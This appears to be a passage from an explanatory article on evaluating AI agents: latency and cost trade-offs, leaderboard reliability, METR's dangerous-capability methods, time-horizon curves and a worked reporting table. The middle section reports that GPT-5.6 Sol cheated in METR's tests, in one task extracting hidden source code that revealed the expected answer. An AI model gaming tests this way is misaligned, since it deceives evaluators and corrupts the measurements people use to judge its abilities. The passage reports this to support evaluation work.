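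Response time can matter as much as money. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for an industrial maintenance agent to use reference documents, both tested on ten scenarios with the same model. Looking up documents once gave 50% to 68% accuracy in 9 to 20 seconds. Searching in several steps gave about 90% in 114 to 146 seconds and used 4.5 to 10 times as many tokens. A technician waiting beside a machine could reasonably choose the single lookup, while a team writing an overnight report could choose the slower, more accurate search.

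Whichever measure a buyer picks, a public leaderboard may not predict the ranking on the buyer's own tasks. Patel and colleagues report on a 149-team competition that had both a public and a hidden test. For the 20 teams they could compare on planning, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.69. For the 13 teams compared on carrying out the plans, it was −0.13, but with so few teams the true value could be anywhere from about −0.64 to 0.45. Buyers who can afford it should therefore test the leading candidates on a sample of their own work.

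### Why evaluations of dangerous capabilities ask the opposite question

A buyer wants to know how well an agent works without modification. An evaluator studying whether a model could help with a cyberattack or automate AI research wants to know what it could do for someone who works hard to get results. If a model can work out how to carry out an attack but puts its commands in the wrong format, it scores zero on the buyer's measure. A determined user could fix the format in an afternoon, so an evaluator who relied on that score would wrongly declare the model harmless.

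METR says it tries to avoid this by first running the model on a small development set of tasks. At this stage, it chooses a suitable harness and makes changes to deal with failures caused by the setup rather than by a lack of ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set. Using separate tasks makes it less likely that the changes merely fit the harness to the test. METR also restarts runs when the infrastructure breaks, repairs faulty tasks, and checks whether the model had enough tokens. Human reviewers examine any run in which the model may have cheated.

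Spurious failures can noticeably change a result. According to the forum thread *tdko's shortform*, without them GPT-5 could have managed tasks of 161 minutes instead of 137 at a 50% success rate.

When runs fail because of the setup, it is better to repair the setup and run the lost tasks again than to leave them out of the average. The lost tasks may be harder than the rest, as they were for GPT-5.4-mini in FindStatBench, so leaving them out could skew the average.

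Some failures are not worth fixing. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find the upper limit of the model's abilities. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, a problem that a better harness might not fix. It also solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and the tests did not establish an upper limit. METR then concluded, partly from the general trend, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

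The number of attempts an evaluation should allow depends on the threat. Pass@k fits an attacker who can try repeatedly without being noticed, since one success is enough. If the first mistake would raise an alarm, the single-run success rate is more relevant.

Cheating shows how much the treatment of failures can matter. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the length of task that the model could complete half the time in three ways:

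| Runs with cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The interval is so wide because leaving the runs out removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. For a buyer, the first rule makes sense because an answer obtained by cheating is useless for new work. A risk evaluator can't tell from a cheating run whether the model could have solved the task honestly, so the first and last estimates work much like worst-case bounds.

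### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

Those estimates are examples of METR's time horizon. It is the length of task at which METR predicts an agent will succeed with a given probability, where length means the time a human expert needs. METR fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. If $h_{50}$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

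$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^{\beta}}.$$

Setting the success probability to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of $h_{80} = h_{50}/4^{1/\beta}$. The 50% and 80% horizons are further apart when the curve is flatter. The following values are from METR's May 2026 update, so they don't cover today's best models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Probably at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | At least 5.2 |
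| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 h 42 min | 54 min | 6.3 |

Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is twice as long as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but Gemini has the longer 80% horizon. Someone who can check the results and discard failures might prefer Opus for long tasks, while someone who needs four successes in five might prefer Gemini, although both estimates are very uncertain. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. When it introduced the current tasks in January, METR (2026) noted that the newest models could already do all but relatively few of them. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

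An 80% success rate is still far below what many unattended systems need. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. Extending the curves above to 99% would give horizons of about four minutes for Gemini and about 20 seconds for Opus, but these figures mainly show how much the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend over time.

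The shape of the curve is questionable even at lower success rates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small gain in ability could move an 80% horizon across most of the 2-to-30-minute range and look like a large gain in reliability.

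A time horizon also doesn't measure whether an agent repeats its successes on a given task, so two agents with the same 80% horizon can differ greatly in pass^k.

Survivorship bias also affects the human task times, because METR calculates most task lengths only from people who completed the task. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed human attempts lengthens the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than the individual values.

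Horizons from everyday work appear to be much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside the companies. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. However, Naam converted the METR-style estimates from models' scores on a different index, which may explain part of the gap.

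Naam also discusses the objection that some real requests are impossible, which matters most at high success rates. If no one can fulfill 15% of requests, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80%. A company that measures horizons on its own work should therefore record which requests a person could have completed.

### What to report for one agent

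A report on one agent can present the main quantities in a seven-row table. In this invented example, an agent attempts each of 50 tasks four times, and each output passes or fails a set of tests.

| Quantity | Result | How it is counted |
|---|---|---|
| Runs started | 212 | 200 planned runs and 12 replacements |
| Infrastructure failures | 12 | Replaced, but included in the cost |
| Valid outputs | 170 of 200 (85%) | The grader could read and score the output |
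| Conditional score | 70.0% | 119 correct outputs among 170 valid ones |
| Delivered score | 59.5% | 119 of 200, with no valid output scored as zero |
| Repeat success | 40% every time, 76% at least once | 20 and 38 of the 50 tasks |
| Cost per accepted output | $21.24 | $424 for runs and $1,700 for reviews, divided by 100 accepted outputs |

Readers who disagree with a rule can apply their own. For example, counting outages against the agent gives a delivered score of 56.1% (119/212). The repeat results show that retries could help on 18 tasks, while the agent failed all four attempts on another 12. The last row uses 100 outputs instead of 119 because reviewers rejected 19 that had passed the tests.

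The cost figures can also help in deciding what to improve. For this agent, better code would save more money than fewer lost runs, because reviews make up 80% of the bill. If the agent produced a valid output in every run and reviewers accepted the same share of them, it would have about 118 accepted outputs at about $20.50 each. If it still lost 30 runs but wrote better code, so that reviewers accepted 118 of the 170 valid outputs, each accepted output would cost $18.00.
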